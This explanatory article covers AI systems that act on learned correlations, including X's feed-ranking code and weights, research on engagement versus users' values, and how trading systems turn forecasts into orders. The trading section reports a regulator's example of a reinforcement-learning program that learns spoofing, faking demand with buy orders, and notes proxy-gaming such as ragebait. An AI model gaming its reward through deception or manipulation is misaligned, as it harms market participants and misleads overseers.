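# Understanding and overseeing AI systems that act on learned correlations rather than explicit models

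## What it means to act on correlations without a model

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person. An automated trading system decides which securities to buy or sell, in what quantity and when. Both work from statistical relations in past data, in most cases without an explicit theory of why people click on things or why prices move. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) describes how developers program the architecture, the training procedure and the data pipeline, and how training then produces a large set of parameters that governs what the system does.

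AI systems that act on learned correlations make money and often work well, but they are awkward to oversee. The people responsible for them have to work out, for example, when a statistical relation is a safe basis for action and how to check a rule that nobody wrote. A market stall can serve as an example to introduce the few terms needed to discuss these problems.

### Two umbrella sellers

Two people sell umbrellas outside the same railway station, and each decides in the evening how many to bring the next morning.

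The first seller has three years of till records. A program finds in them that the stall sells about 40 umbrellas on the day after poor sunglasses sales and about 12 on the day after good ones. This is a *learned correlation*, a statistical relation between inputs and outcomes that a system has fitted to past data, with no claim about why it holds. The seller does not need to know why. If nothing about the stall changes, the pattern will probably hold tomorrow.

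The second seller reasons from the weather. Grey skies tend to last more than a day, rain catches some commuters without an umbrella, and a fraction of those will pay ten pounds to stay dry. This is an *explicit model*, a stated account of how a domain works whose parts people can read, question and test. Someone who suspects that commuters now check the forecast before leaving home, for example, can test that link alone. It is also a *causal model*, because people can use it to predict what would happen if someone changed something, as well as what tends to go together. Explicit models need not be causal. If a card on the stall states that demand climbs from September and peaks in November, anyone can check that claim, but no one can use it to predict the effect of a price cut.

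An *intervention* is an action that sets some quantity from outside instead of observing it. Suppose the first seller stops stocking sunglasses. Sunglasses sales are now zero every day, so the program forecasts 40 umbrellas for each morning of a dry July. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, uses notation to distinguish observation from intervention. The program estimated p(y | x), the distribution of umbrella sales y on days when sunglasses sales x happened to be low. The seller now needs p(y | do(x)), the distribution of y when somebody forces x to be low. In the old records a low x was a sign of cloud, but it no longer indicates anything about the weather once the seller sets x by hand.

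The *decision rule* is the step that turns predictions into an action, such as a ranking or an order to buy. Suppose a seller buys umbrellas for £4 and sells them for £10, so each missed sale loses £6, while storing an unsold umbrella overnight costs £1. The best rule is to bring enough to meet demand on six days out of seven, because 6/(6 + 1) = 6/7, and that usually means bringing more than the average forecast. If unsold umbrellas were worthless by morning, each leftover would cost £4 and the target would fall to 6/(6 + 4), or six days in ten, so the seller would bring fewer umbrellas even though the correlation behind the forecast was the same.

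If the program also chooses which umbrellas to stock, and the owner scores it by the number sold, it may well end up stocking flimsy ones. Flimsy umbrellas break in the first strong wind and their buyers come back for another, which raises the score. The number sold is a *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity a system is built to raise in place of what its designers or users want. Brunnermeier connects the problem with such proxies to Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

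The second seller may also rely on a learned correlation to get the weather forecast. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) uses Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast as an example of a system that treats the atmosphere as a very large statistical prediction problem and does not enforce known physical laws. A seller who gets tomorrow's rain forecast from GraphCast and then reasons about wet commuters is using learned correlations to predict the weather and an explicit model to predict what the commuters will do.

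### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians were arguing about whether this way of working is respectable before social media feeds existed. The best-known statement in that debate is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. In what Breiman called the data modelling culture, statisticians assume what is inside the box, often something simple like a linear regression, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. In the algorithmic modelling culture, they treat the inside as unknown and look for any function f(x) that predicts y well on cases kept out of the fitting. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and 2% in the algorithmic one.

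Breiman complained that data modellers draw conclusions about their model's mechanism and present them as conclusions about nature's mechanism. The usual checks of fit do little to prevent this, because many different models pass them. With thirty candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations will fit within one per cent of the best while identifying different variables as important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell incompatible stories about the same facts. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that data modellers would therefore have no way to determine which model generated the data.

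One of Breiman's demonstrations used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements on each, to predict who survived. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard tool in medicine, had an error rate of 17.4%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, had one of 12.3%. Different measurements also stood out in each method, 7 and 11 in the regression and 12 and 17 in the forest. A forest using either 12 or 17 alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. Breiman concluded that the better predictor also gives better information about the underlying mechanism. Examples like this one, which included only 32 deaths, are weak support for such a broad conclusion, and a measurement can predict death very well without helping to cause it.

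Of the replies the journal printed to Breiman's paper, the one from the British statistician David Cox bears most directly on systems that act. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black-box approach can be better when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warning. But he objected that much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as predicting how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect yearly cancer cases in the United States. The sunglasses example raises the same problem. Breiman conceded the point, and thought that when the data address a question only indirectly, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, common sense and knowledge of the subject.

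Pearl first thought Breiman's two cultures of statistical modeling separated description from causation. On rereading Breiman's paper, he decided that both are descriptive, but only one produces descriptions people can interpret. A regression equation can at least be read causally, but accurate predictions don't establish that the causal reading is correct. Pearl holds that answering a policy question requires either experimental data or assumptions that substitute for them.

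The dispute has since eased. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) suggests that the best sign of the essay's influence is how much less relevant it now seems, since each side has taken up the other's concerns. But the algorithmic culture's share of research has been growing. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the scientific literature for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications. They report that predictive methods are displacing explanatory ones even in health and the social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted models they could interpret.

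### Unstated is not the same as absent or unreadable

People often say that a feed or a trading program "has no model". This can mean that it has no model of any kind, that it has no explicit model, or that people cannot read the model it has. One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false.

A feed that shows posts newest first and a standing order to buy £100 of an index fund each month have no model at all, because they predict nothing. A recommender fitted to clicks does have a model in the statistician's sense, a function from inputs to a forecast, but it has no stated account of its readers. Whether training can leave a hidden model of the domain inside that function is disputed. A system without an explicit model can still draw on human knowledge. When Breiman built a program to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, he used what chemists knew about its traces to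 design 1,500 yes-or-no questions, then used the data to determine how to combine them. The program was right about 95% of the time.

A model can be readable without describing how nature produces the data. A single decision tree makes no assumption about that process, yet Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree fitted to delays in criminal trials. One branch singled out a slow district, and on the way out he heard a judge say that he had known those people were dragging their feet. A forest of a hundred such trees predicts much better, but Breiman gave it an F for interpretability. He also pointed out that an explicit model can be hard to read. The quantum-mechanical equations for a system of molecules are extraordinarily hard to interpret, although physicists have written down every term.

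Distinguishing a model from a readable approximation of it guards against false comfort. Breiman describes a computer scientist at a money management company who picked stocks with large neural networks. When asked how he explained them to clients, he said that he fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees. This kept the clients happy, but the networks were still choosing the stocks. How much a model's opacity matters depends on what the model is used for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity weakens scientists' control only for a narrow set of aims, provided they have some way to check the predictions against the standards of their field.

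### Intellectual debt and the aspirin case

Doctors have long used treatments before anyone could explain how they work. Drug companies have traditionally tried substances on animals and then on patients, and kept what worked. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil has stated that its mechanism is unknown. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when the answer comes first and the explanation later, if at all. Taking on this debt can be sensible, but a user without a theory gets no warning when conditions move outside the range in which the answer worked, and cannot easily foresee how one unexplained thing will interact with another. Machine learning produces unexplained answers in far more fields than drug discovery did.

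Aspirin is the standard example of a case where acting on correlations without a model did little harm. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. No one explained its mechanism until 1971, and according to Brunnermeier the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed the drug.

He uses the case to illustrate a definition of understanding that says when a missing explanation matters. A person or machine understands something only with respect to a particular question, and does so when its picture of the world (its representation) gives an answer that any deeper correct account would leave standing. The question has to specify the quantity wanted, a; the class of interventions under which the answer must stay right; and a tolerance, ε, within which two answers count as the same. A representation M then passes if, for every correct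 refinement M′ and every intervention i in the class,

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the first umbrella seller has a tolerance of five umbrellas and wants to know how many sell, on average, after a poor day for sunglasses, with the stall run as usual. Adding clouds and commuters to the account might change the answer from 40 to 42, which is within the tolerance, so the fitted pattern passes. If the seller instead wants to know how many will sell on a July morning after the sunglasses are gone, the deeper account changes the answer from 40 to about 12, and the same pattern fails. On this definition, whether a representation counts as understanding depends on the question. Similarly, the clinical record on aspirin was enough for prescribing it but not for designing a better painkiller, where knowledge of the mechanism did help.

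Brunnermeier acknowledges that, under this definition, a claim to understanding can be refuted but never finally confirmed. A refinement that overturns the answer refutes the claim, but nobody can try the refinements that science has yet to find. A doctor in 1950 could therefore only bet that aspirin passed this test. Brunnermeier considers it a good bet because the drug's effects are stable, society could trust the institutions that tested it, and aspirin does not adapt to the people who take it, plan around them or fabricate evidence about itself.

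Without those conditions, ignorance of the mechanism can become a disadvantage against an opponent. Brunnermeier calls understanding between two parties *asymmetric*, for some class of questions, when one understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, while the other's best picture of the first fails the test above and is therefore systematically wrong. Two trading programs that cannot predict each other don't meet this definition, because neither understands the other. An erratic program doesn't meet it just by being hard to predict, because it would also have to understand its opponent.

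This standard is demanding, and not every opaque system meets it. A recommender that predicts clicks accurately under the present page design, but would fail if the design changed, has a predictive advantage over its users without understanding them in Brunnermeier's sense. He presents the idea as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and his proposals for markets rest on that scenario rather than on a measurement of it. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan doubted that AI differs from humans in kind. He asked whether humans are any easier to explain or align, and noted that finance already uses capital, collateral and margin requirements to protect against behaviour that cannot be explained.

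### Why feeds and trading

Social media feeds and automated trading are good recurring examples because the correlations they rely on, unlike aspirin's effects, can change when systems act on them. What a feed shows people can change what they do next, and their reactions become data for the next round of training. A price pattern that earns money attracts other traders, whose orders can weaken or remove it.

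Feeds and trading systems also tend to fail for different reasons. A feed is usually built to raise *engagement*, meaning recorded reactions to content such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It may correctly predict what people will click on, but engagement is a poor measure of what they would want on reflection. Profit is much closer to what a trading firm wants, so a trading system's failures more often come from unreliable correlations. In a hypothetical case from Brunnermeier, a system trained on decades of falling interest rates may in effect learn to hold long-term bonds, because they paid off throughout the training period, and keep holding them after rates start to rise.

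## How a recommender turns predicted reactions into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed in stages during 2026. The first release came in January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model that outsiders can run and updated its description of the pipeline. In August, the company released the weight given to each predicted reaction, according to a TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run exactly this code, but it is detailed enough for readers to follow one request from start to finish and see how predictions become a ranked list.

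### Finding the candidates

"For You" is the feed people see by default when they open X. It mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from accounts they don't. For each request, the system first fetches the person's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then narrows the recent posts on X to a few thousand worth scoring.

For followed accounts this is easy. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones by accounts on the person's list. Finding good posts by strangers is harder, and for this X uses a *two-tower model*, a pair of neural networks that turn people and posts into lists of numbers of the same length. One network, the user tower, converts a person's history and other traits into a list u. The other, the candidate tower, converts each post into a list v. The system retrieves the posts with the highest dot product, which it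 gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Suppose the lists had only two entries and a reader's list was (0.9, 0.2). A post with the list (0.8, 0.1) would get 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a post with the list (0.1, 0.9) would get 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the system would pick the first over the second. In the small model that X released, the lists have 256 entries. Engineers usually train such networks so that a person's list has a high dot product with the lists of posts the person engaged with. They don't decide what each entry stands for, and an entry may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

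The two networks process people and posts separately. This keeps retrieval fast, because the system can compute the lists of numbers for posts ahead of time and then needs only one new list per request. It also makes retrieval crude, because the whole match between reader and post has to fit into one sum. A slower model therefore does the ranking.

Before that model runs, filters remove duplicates, posts that are too old, the reader's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with muted words, and posts the reader has already seen.

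### Predicting the reactions

The ranking model is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind large language models, in which each item in a sequence can draw information from other items. X adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The items are the reader's past engagements and the candidate posts, instead of the pieces of text that a language model processes. For each candidate, the model outputs a probability for each way the reader might react.

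X's May description lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on a post and following its author. Four of the fifteen are signs of displeasure: choosing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, puts the number of reactions at about sixty. All of these predictions are learned correlations. The model may estimate that a reader has a 4% chance of replying to a post without estimating whether the reply would be friendly.

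X lets each candidate post draw on the reader's history but blocks it from using the other posts in the batch, so its score doesn't depend on which posts are scored with it. The system can therefore store and reuse scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it keeps up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds, which is why refreshing the app after a minute often brings back much the same feed.

The model scores each post as if it were the only one on the screen. A reader who would like one post about an election may be tired of the subject by the tenth, but the ten separate scores don't reflect this, so later steps have to correct for it.

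### The weighted sum

The decision rule at the centre of the feed is a single line:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(reaction i)

Here P(reaction i) is the model's estimate of the probability that this reader will react in way i, and wᵢ is a weight set by people at X. If each reaction i gave a post wᵢ points and the probabilities were accurate, the score would be the post's expected number of points from this reader.

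Social Media Today reports the main August weights, which Truman Dickerson of Business Insider read from the source code. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's post about the same code, gives matching figures to one decimal place.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 each |
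| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose post A is a pleasant holiday photograph and post B is a provocative political opinion. The probabilities below are invented, and the example includes only likes, replies and reports.

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
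|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | −234 × 0.0001 = −0.0234 | 0.0766 |
| Post B | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | −234 × 0.0003 = −0.0702 | 0.1448 |

B, the post that people argue with, scores almost twice as high as A because of the reply term, even though the reader is more than three times as likely to like A and three times as likely to report B. B would fall below A if its chance of being reported roughly doubled, to about 0.0006. In the real system, the terms left out here could also change the order, for example if many readers of B were likely to mute its author.

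*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one reader's reactions, not counts of what other people have already done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded after the August release by dividing 234 by 0.5. A report is usually very unlikely, so even a weight of −234 took only 0.07 points from post B.

*X published the real rules of reach* reports that a comment in the code explains the weights as reflecting both how much X values a reaction and how often it happens. A rare reaction needs a large weight to have any influence, so the table doesn't show that X values a reply as much as ten likes.

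These numbers also go out of date quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* found a like weight of 0.708 and a "not interested" weight of −55.72 in a later release, from late November or early December, with the report weight still at −234. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms often change their weights and that Twitter had already updated the file once.

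### From scores to a screen

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that the August code makes after the sum, and they have a large effect on the feed. If a post's total is negative, the system compresses it into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks the post below every post with a non-negative total. Original posts from accounts the reader follows keep their full score, while the system multiplies the scores of all other posts, including replies and reposts from those accounts, by 0.75.

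Another adjustment stops one busy author from filling the screen. An author's first post in a batch keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down towards a floor of 25%. In general, a post that comes after k others by the same author has its score multiplied by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

The system can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, because the model can learn little from a post that nobody sees. The model scores each post separately, so a final reshuffle penalises posts that are too similar to each other. This makes the feed more varied but lowers its total score somewhat.

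The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because a last set of checks, for things like spam and graphic violence, removes some posts after the ranking. Twenty-six of these checks do not apply when the reader follows the author, so a post can reach a follower and never appear in anyone else's feed. Finally, the program that inserts advertisements may reorder posts so that each advertisement sits next to suitable content.

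### What training decides and what people decide

In its May description, X wrote, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person designed because they expected it to help with prediction. Breiman's 1,500 yes-or-no questions about chlorine compounds were such features. For a feed, an engineer might calculate how often a reader liked an author's posts in the past month. X's transformer instead receives the reader's sequence of engagements, and training determines which patterns in it matter.

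The claim is plausible for the part of the system that predicts reactions, but it is not true of the feed as a whole. Its wording, "most heuristics", allows for exceptions. People chose which reactions to predict and how much weight to give each one. They also set the age limit on posts, the discount for strangers and the rule on repeated authors. One filter in the August code was written specifically for Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment quotes the relevant statute. Musk's description of the feed as "purely AI" driven since November 2025, which Social Media Today reported, is therefore too strong.

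Someone overseeing the system can read the reply weight, argue that 5 is too high and propose 2, but no one can read the model's reasons for predicting a 4% chance of a reply in the same way. Knowing the weight is also not enough to work out which posts gain from it, because that depends on what the model has learned about who replies to what.

### Engagement as a stand-in for value

Social media feeds typically rank posts by a weighted combination of predicted interactions, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Facebook's Feed also draws posts from people's connections and from accounts they don't yet know. Meta, Facebook's owner, says its goal is to show posts that people "find valuable".

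Value of that kind does not appear in a platform's records, so platforms rely on engagement, such as the likes, replies and viewing times they record in enormous numbers for each person. Ziv Epstein gave this explanation in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Engagement is thus a proxy objective, and it can go wrong because the weighted sum has only one term for replies, whether a post interested the person or made them furious. A reader may well reply to post B and still prefer never to have seen it.

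To study how often this happens, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which the researchers used as a record of the posts available from accounts the participants had chosen. Participants also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

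The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be amplified in "For You". The effect was strongest for a group of values they call conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security (a regression coefficient of 0.133). Posts expressing openness to change were also slightly more likely to be amplified (0.034). Posts expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) or self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and nature (−0.054), were less likely to be amplified.

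They then used a rank correlation to compare each person's own ranking of the values with these results. The correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. For amplification, the average was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), so among posts from followed accounts, the feed's ranking tended to favour those that matched people's values less.

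The study also recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected, which gives a clue to the cause.

| Average correlation with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fit their values. Replies did not follow this pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not fit their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but in the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which some users, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, the system shows them more such posts because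 of those replies, and it then learns from the new replies.

### How far the evidence goes

The mismatch is better established than this explanation. The personal engagement data cover 961 reactions by 149 people, and if the 6.8% refers to that set, the argument about replies rests on about 65 reactions. The study was also observational, and its authors say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. The results also suggest another contributing cause. Across the platform, the posts that drew the most engagement expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a ranking that favoured widely popular posts could produce a similar gap between the parties even if Democrats never replied in anger.

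The effect is also small and differs by party. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero. In a second, preregistered study, it was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and negative for Democrats (−0.199). The safest reading is that X's ranking worked against the stated values of Democrats and was roughly neutral for Republicans. Stanford HAI's article goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, and the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

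The analysis of amplification also used only posts from followed accounts, so it cannot show what two-tower retrieval does when it adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The feeds date from 2024, before the ranking that Musk called "purely AI" and before the August 2026 weights, in which a reply counts as much as ten likes instead of 27. The study is good evidence about a feed built on the same principle, but it did not measure the current feed.

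A more basic objection is that people's values may be a poor guide to the posts they want. Someone who cares about kindness might still want to read about cruelty. Studies that ask people about the posts themselves avoid this problem. In one such study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a timeline sorted by date. Users judged the ranking worse for political posts, where the ones it picked tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the engagement ranking was clearly better by the company's measure, the time people spent on the platform.

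Two further studies support this. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds based on values they had chosen, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. This finding is weaker than a negative correlation, because it means only that the engagement ranking was no guide to what these people had asked for. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished content that tends to draw engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should put first.

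What people say they want may also be a flawed measure. They may describe a more high-minded feed than they would enjoy, and a feed matched to their stated values could become an echo chamber, a risk that Epstein himself raised in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But replies are an especially weak sign of approval. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by confirming that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into angry responses. Bier said that X had changed this the month before by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. His statement, as quoted by 404 Media, included no data.

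The change in the August code is smaller than Bier's phrase suggests. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X quadruples the reply weight, adding 15 to the usual 5, when the post is an original and the reader and author follow each other. If the holiday photograph in the earlier example came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.0766 to 0.2266, and it would beat the stranger's political post.

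Mick reports that X went further in November by labelling posts that seem designed to solicit replies, and that X's notes say predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be active yet. With both changes, the model still predicts replies without regard to their tone, and X's engineers limit when a predicted reply can help a post.

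## How a trading system turns weak forecasts into orders

Like X's feed, an automated trading system combines a model that makes predictions with a decision rule that acts on them. Its predictions are usually much weaker than the feed's, because when traders notice a strong pattern in prices, their trades tend to erase it. A forecast that gets the direction of a share price right 51 times in 100 is hard to tell apart from luck, but it can still earn good money if a firm can use it thousands of times and keep its trading costs low.

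### From market data to an order

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, describes the system of a firm that quotes buying and selling prices for currencies. The system continuously takes in prices, the firm's own holdings, news, central bank data and analysts' reports. Language models turn the text into numerical signals, such as a score for how optimistic the news is. These models are too slow to help quote a price, so the firm keeps several steps between their output and the market. Other models then forecast prices and client demand, measure risk and estimate what each trade will cost. Algorithms use these results to set quotes and place orders, which must pass automatic limits on size and price before they reach the market.

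A made-up example with a single share shows the arithmetic. The system first turns raw records into inputs, such as the share's return over the past hour and the balance between waiting buy and sell orders. Firms also use less obvious data. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, mentions satellite images, weather and transcripts of earnings calls. It cites a 2024 survey in which 43% of investment managers used AI to bring such data into their models.

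A model fitted to past data then turns the inputs into a forecast f, the share's expected return over the next day. Suppose the share typically moves 1% a day and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the actual moves. A typical forecast is then 0.02 × 1% = 0.02%, and 0.04% is a strong one.

The position rule weighs this forecast against risk and trading cost. One simple version picks the holding x, in pounds, that gives the highest value of

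f·x − (λ/2)·σ²·x² − c·|x − x₀|

The first term is the expected profit. The second is a penalty for risk, where σ is the size of a typical daily move and λ measures how much the firm dislikes risk. The third is the cost of trading, where x₀ is the current holding and c is the cost per pound traded.

With a strong forecast of 0.04%, a σ of 1% and a λ of 0.000002, the best holding would be f/(λσ²), or £2 million, if trading were free. With a trading cost of 0.01%, a firm that owns none of the share should buy only (f − c)/(λσ²), or £1.5 million. A firm that holds £3 million should sell down to (f + c)/(λσ²), or £2.5 million, and one that holds £2 million should do nothing. The same forecast can therefore lead to a purchase, a sale or no order. If the share's typical daily move doubled to 2%, the firm with no holding would buy only £375,000 worth. If trading cost 0.05%, it would buy nothing.

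Buying £1.5 million of shares at once would push up the price, so an execution program splits the order. A common method aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price over a period, with larger trades counting for more. If the order is for 60,000 shares and the program expects 10% of the day's trading to happen in the first half-hour, it buys 6,000 shares then. FMSB cites this kind of program as an example of a limited role for AI, in which learned models forecast price and volume and ordinary code splits the order. Other execution programs learn to vary the pace as conditions change. AFM warns that even when an order is split, other firms' algorithms may learn to recognise the steady buying, buy first and make the large investor pay more.

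### Which steps the system learns

Trading systems differ in how many of these steps they learn from data. A *fixed rule* might buy a share whenever its average price over the past 50 days rises above its average over the past 200. The program learns nothing from data, and anyone can read the rule. But a person may have chosen 50 and 200 because they worked well on past prices, in which case the rule still contains a learned correlation.

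In *supervised forecasting*, a model trains on past cases with known outcomes. One case might pair the inputs at ten o'clock with the share's return by eleven. People still write the position rule, and they can check each forecast against the actual outcome. FMSB puts much weight on this check because it works even when nobody can explain which inputs produced the forecast.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, such as profit or a low execution cost. The program may turn inputs directly into an order without producing a forecast that anyone could check. It may also find actions that its designers never considered. In an illustration from AFM, a program tasked with selling learns to submit buy orders first, because the appearance of demand raises the price. This is a form of market manipulation called spoofing, and the program could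 learn it even if nothing in its reward refers to deception.

A *language-model agent* takes in prices, news and company reports, writes an analysis and outputs "buy", "sell" or "hold". Some versions use several copies of a model in different roles, such as analyst and risk manager. Unlike a forecaster trained only on data a firm chose, the underlying model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, including accounts of how markets moved.

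Real systems mix these methods. FMSB's currency dealer uses language models to produce signals, standard statistical models to measure risk, reinforcement learning to adjust quotes and orders, and fixed limits to block bad ones.

### What firms use and how much they delegate

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in trading. AFM found in 2023 that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. According to FMSB, firms most often use AI as an input to a larger system, for example to forecast prices or to estimate how easily they can trade without moving the market. FMSB also lists programs that choose between exchanges or split orders, and many of these were widely used before the recent advances in AI.

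Agents that trade on their own are much rarer. AFM says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. FMSB says that humans still supervise AI in trading and that it knows of no generative AI in direct trading applications. FMSB has some interest in giving this account, because it represents the industry and argues that existing rules are largely adequate, but AFM, which is a regulator, gives a similar one.

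The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions, and 80% of them had deployed AI agents. In the survey, 80% of firms reported having agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents to execute trades within the coming year.

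Large trading firms seem to be cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). The finance professor Michael Sury gives examples of how such firms use AI instead in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Man Group's AlphaGPT drafts reasons for trades and flags oddities in data, and at Bridgewater a portfolio manager must sign off on any trade the firm's system suggests.

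These figures do not mean that people approve most orders, because the survey asked about agents, and a learned forecaster that feeds an ordinary order program may not count as one. FMSB says that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. People supervise such systems largely by setting limits, watching results and stepping in when something looks wrong. The survey also covered insurers and other firms that may do little trading, so 9% may be too low for firms that mainly trade.

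### Why a correlation of 0.02 can pay

Investors often judge a strategy by its *information ratio*, its average yearly profit relative to a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that profit. A rule of thumb relates this to the quality and number of forecasts:

information ratio ≈ ρ × √N

Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and N is the number of independent bets made in a year.

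Coin-toss bets show where the square root comes from. Suppose each bet wins or loses £1 and the system is right 51% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. One bet has an expected profit of 2p and a standard deviation of about £1. If the system bets on ten shares on each of 250 trading days, it makes 2,500 bets with a total expected profit of 2,500 × 2p = £50. Wins and losses partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, to √2,500 × £1 = £50. The information ratio is therefore £50/£50 = 1.0, and the system should lose money in only about one year in six. Trading costs of 2p a bet would wipe out the expected profit.

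The cancelling works only if the bets are independent. Suppose instead that the results of every pair of bets have a correlation r of just 0.01. The effective number of bets is then

N / (1 + (N − 1)·r) = 2,500 / 25.99 ≈ 96

and the information ratio falls to 0.02 × √96, or about 0.2. The expected profit is still £50, but the standard deviation is now about £255 and the system loses money in roughly 42% of years. Placing more bets barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here.

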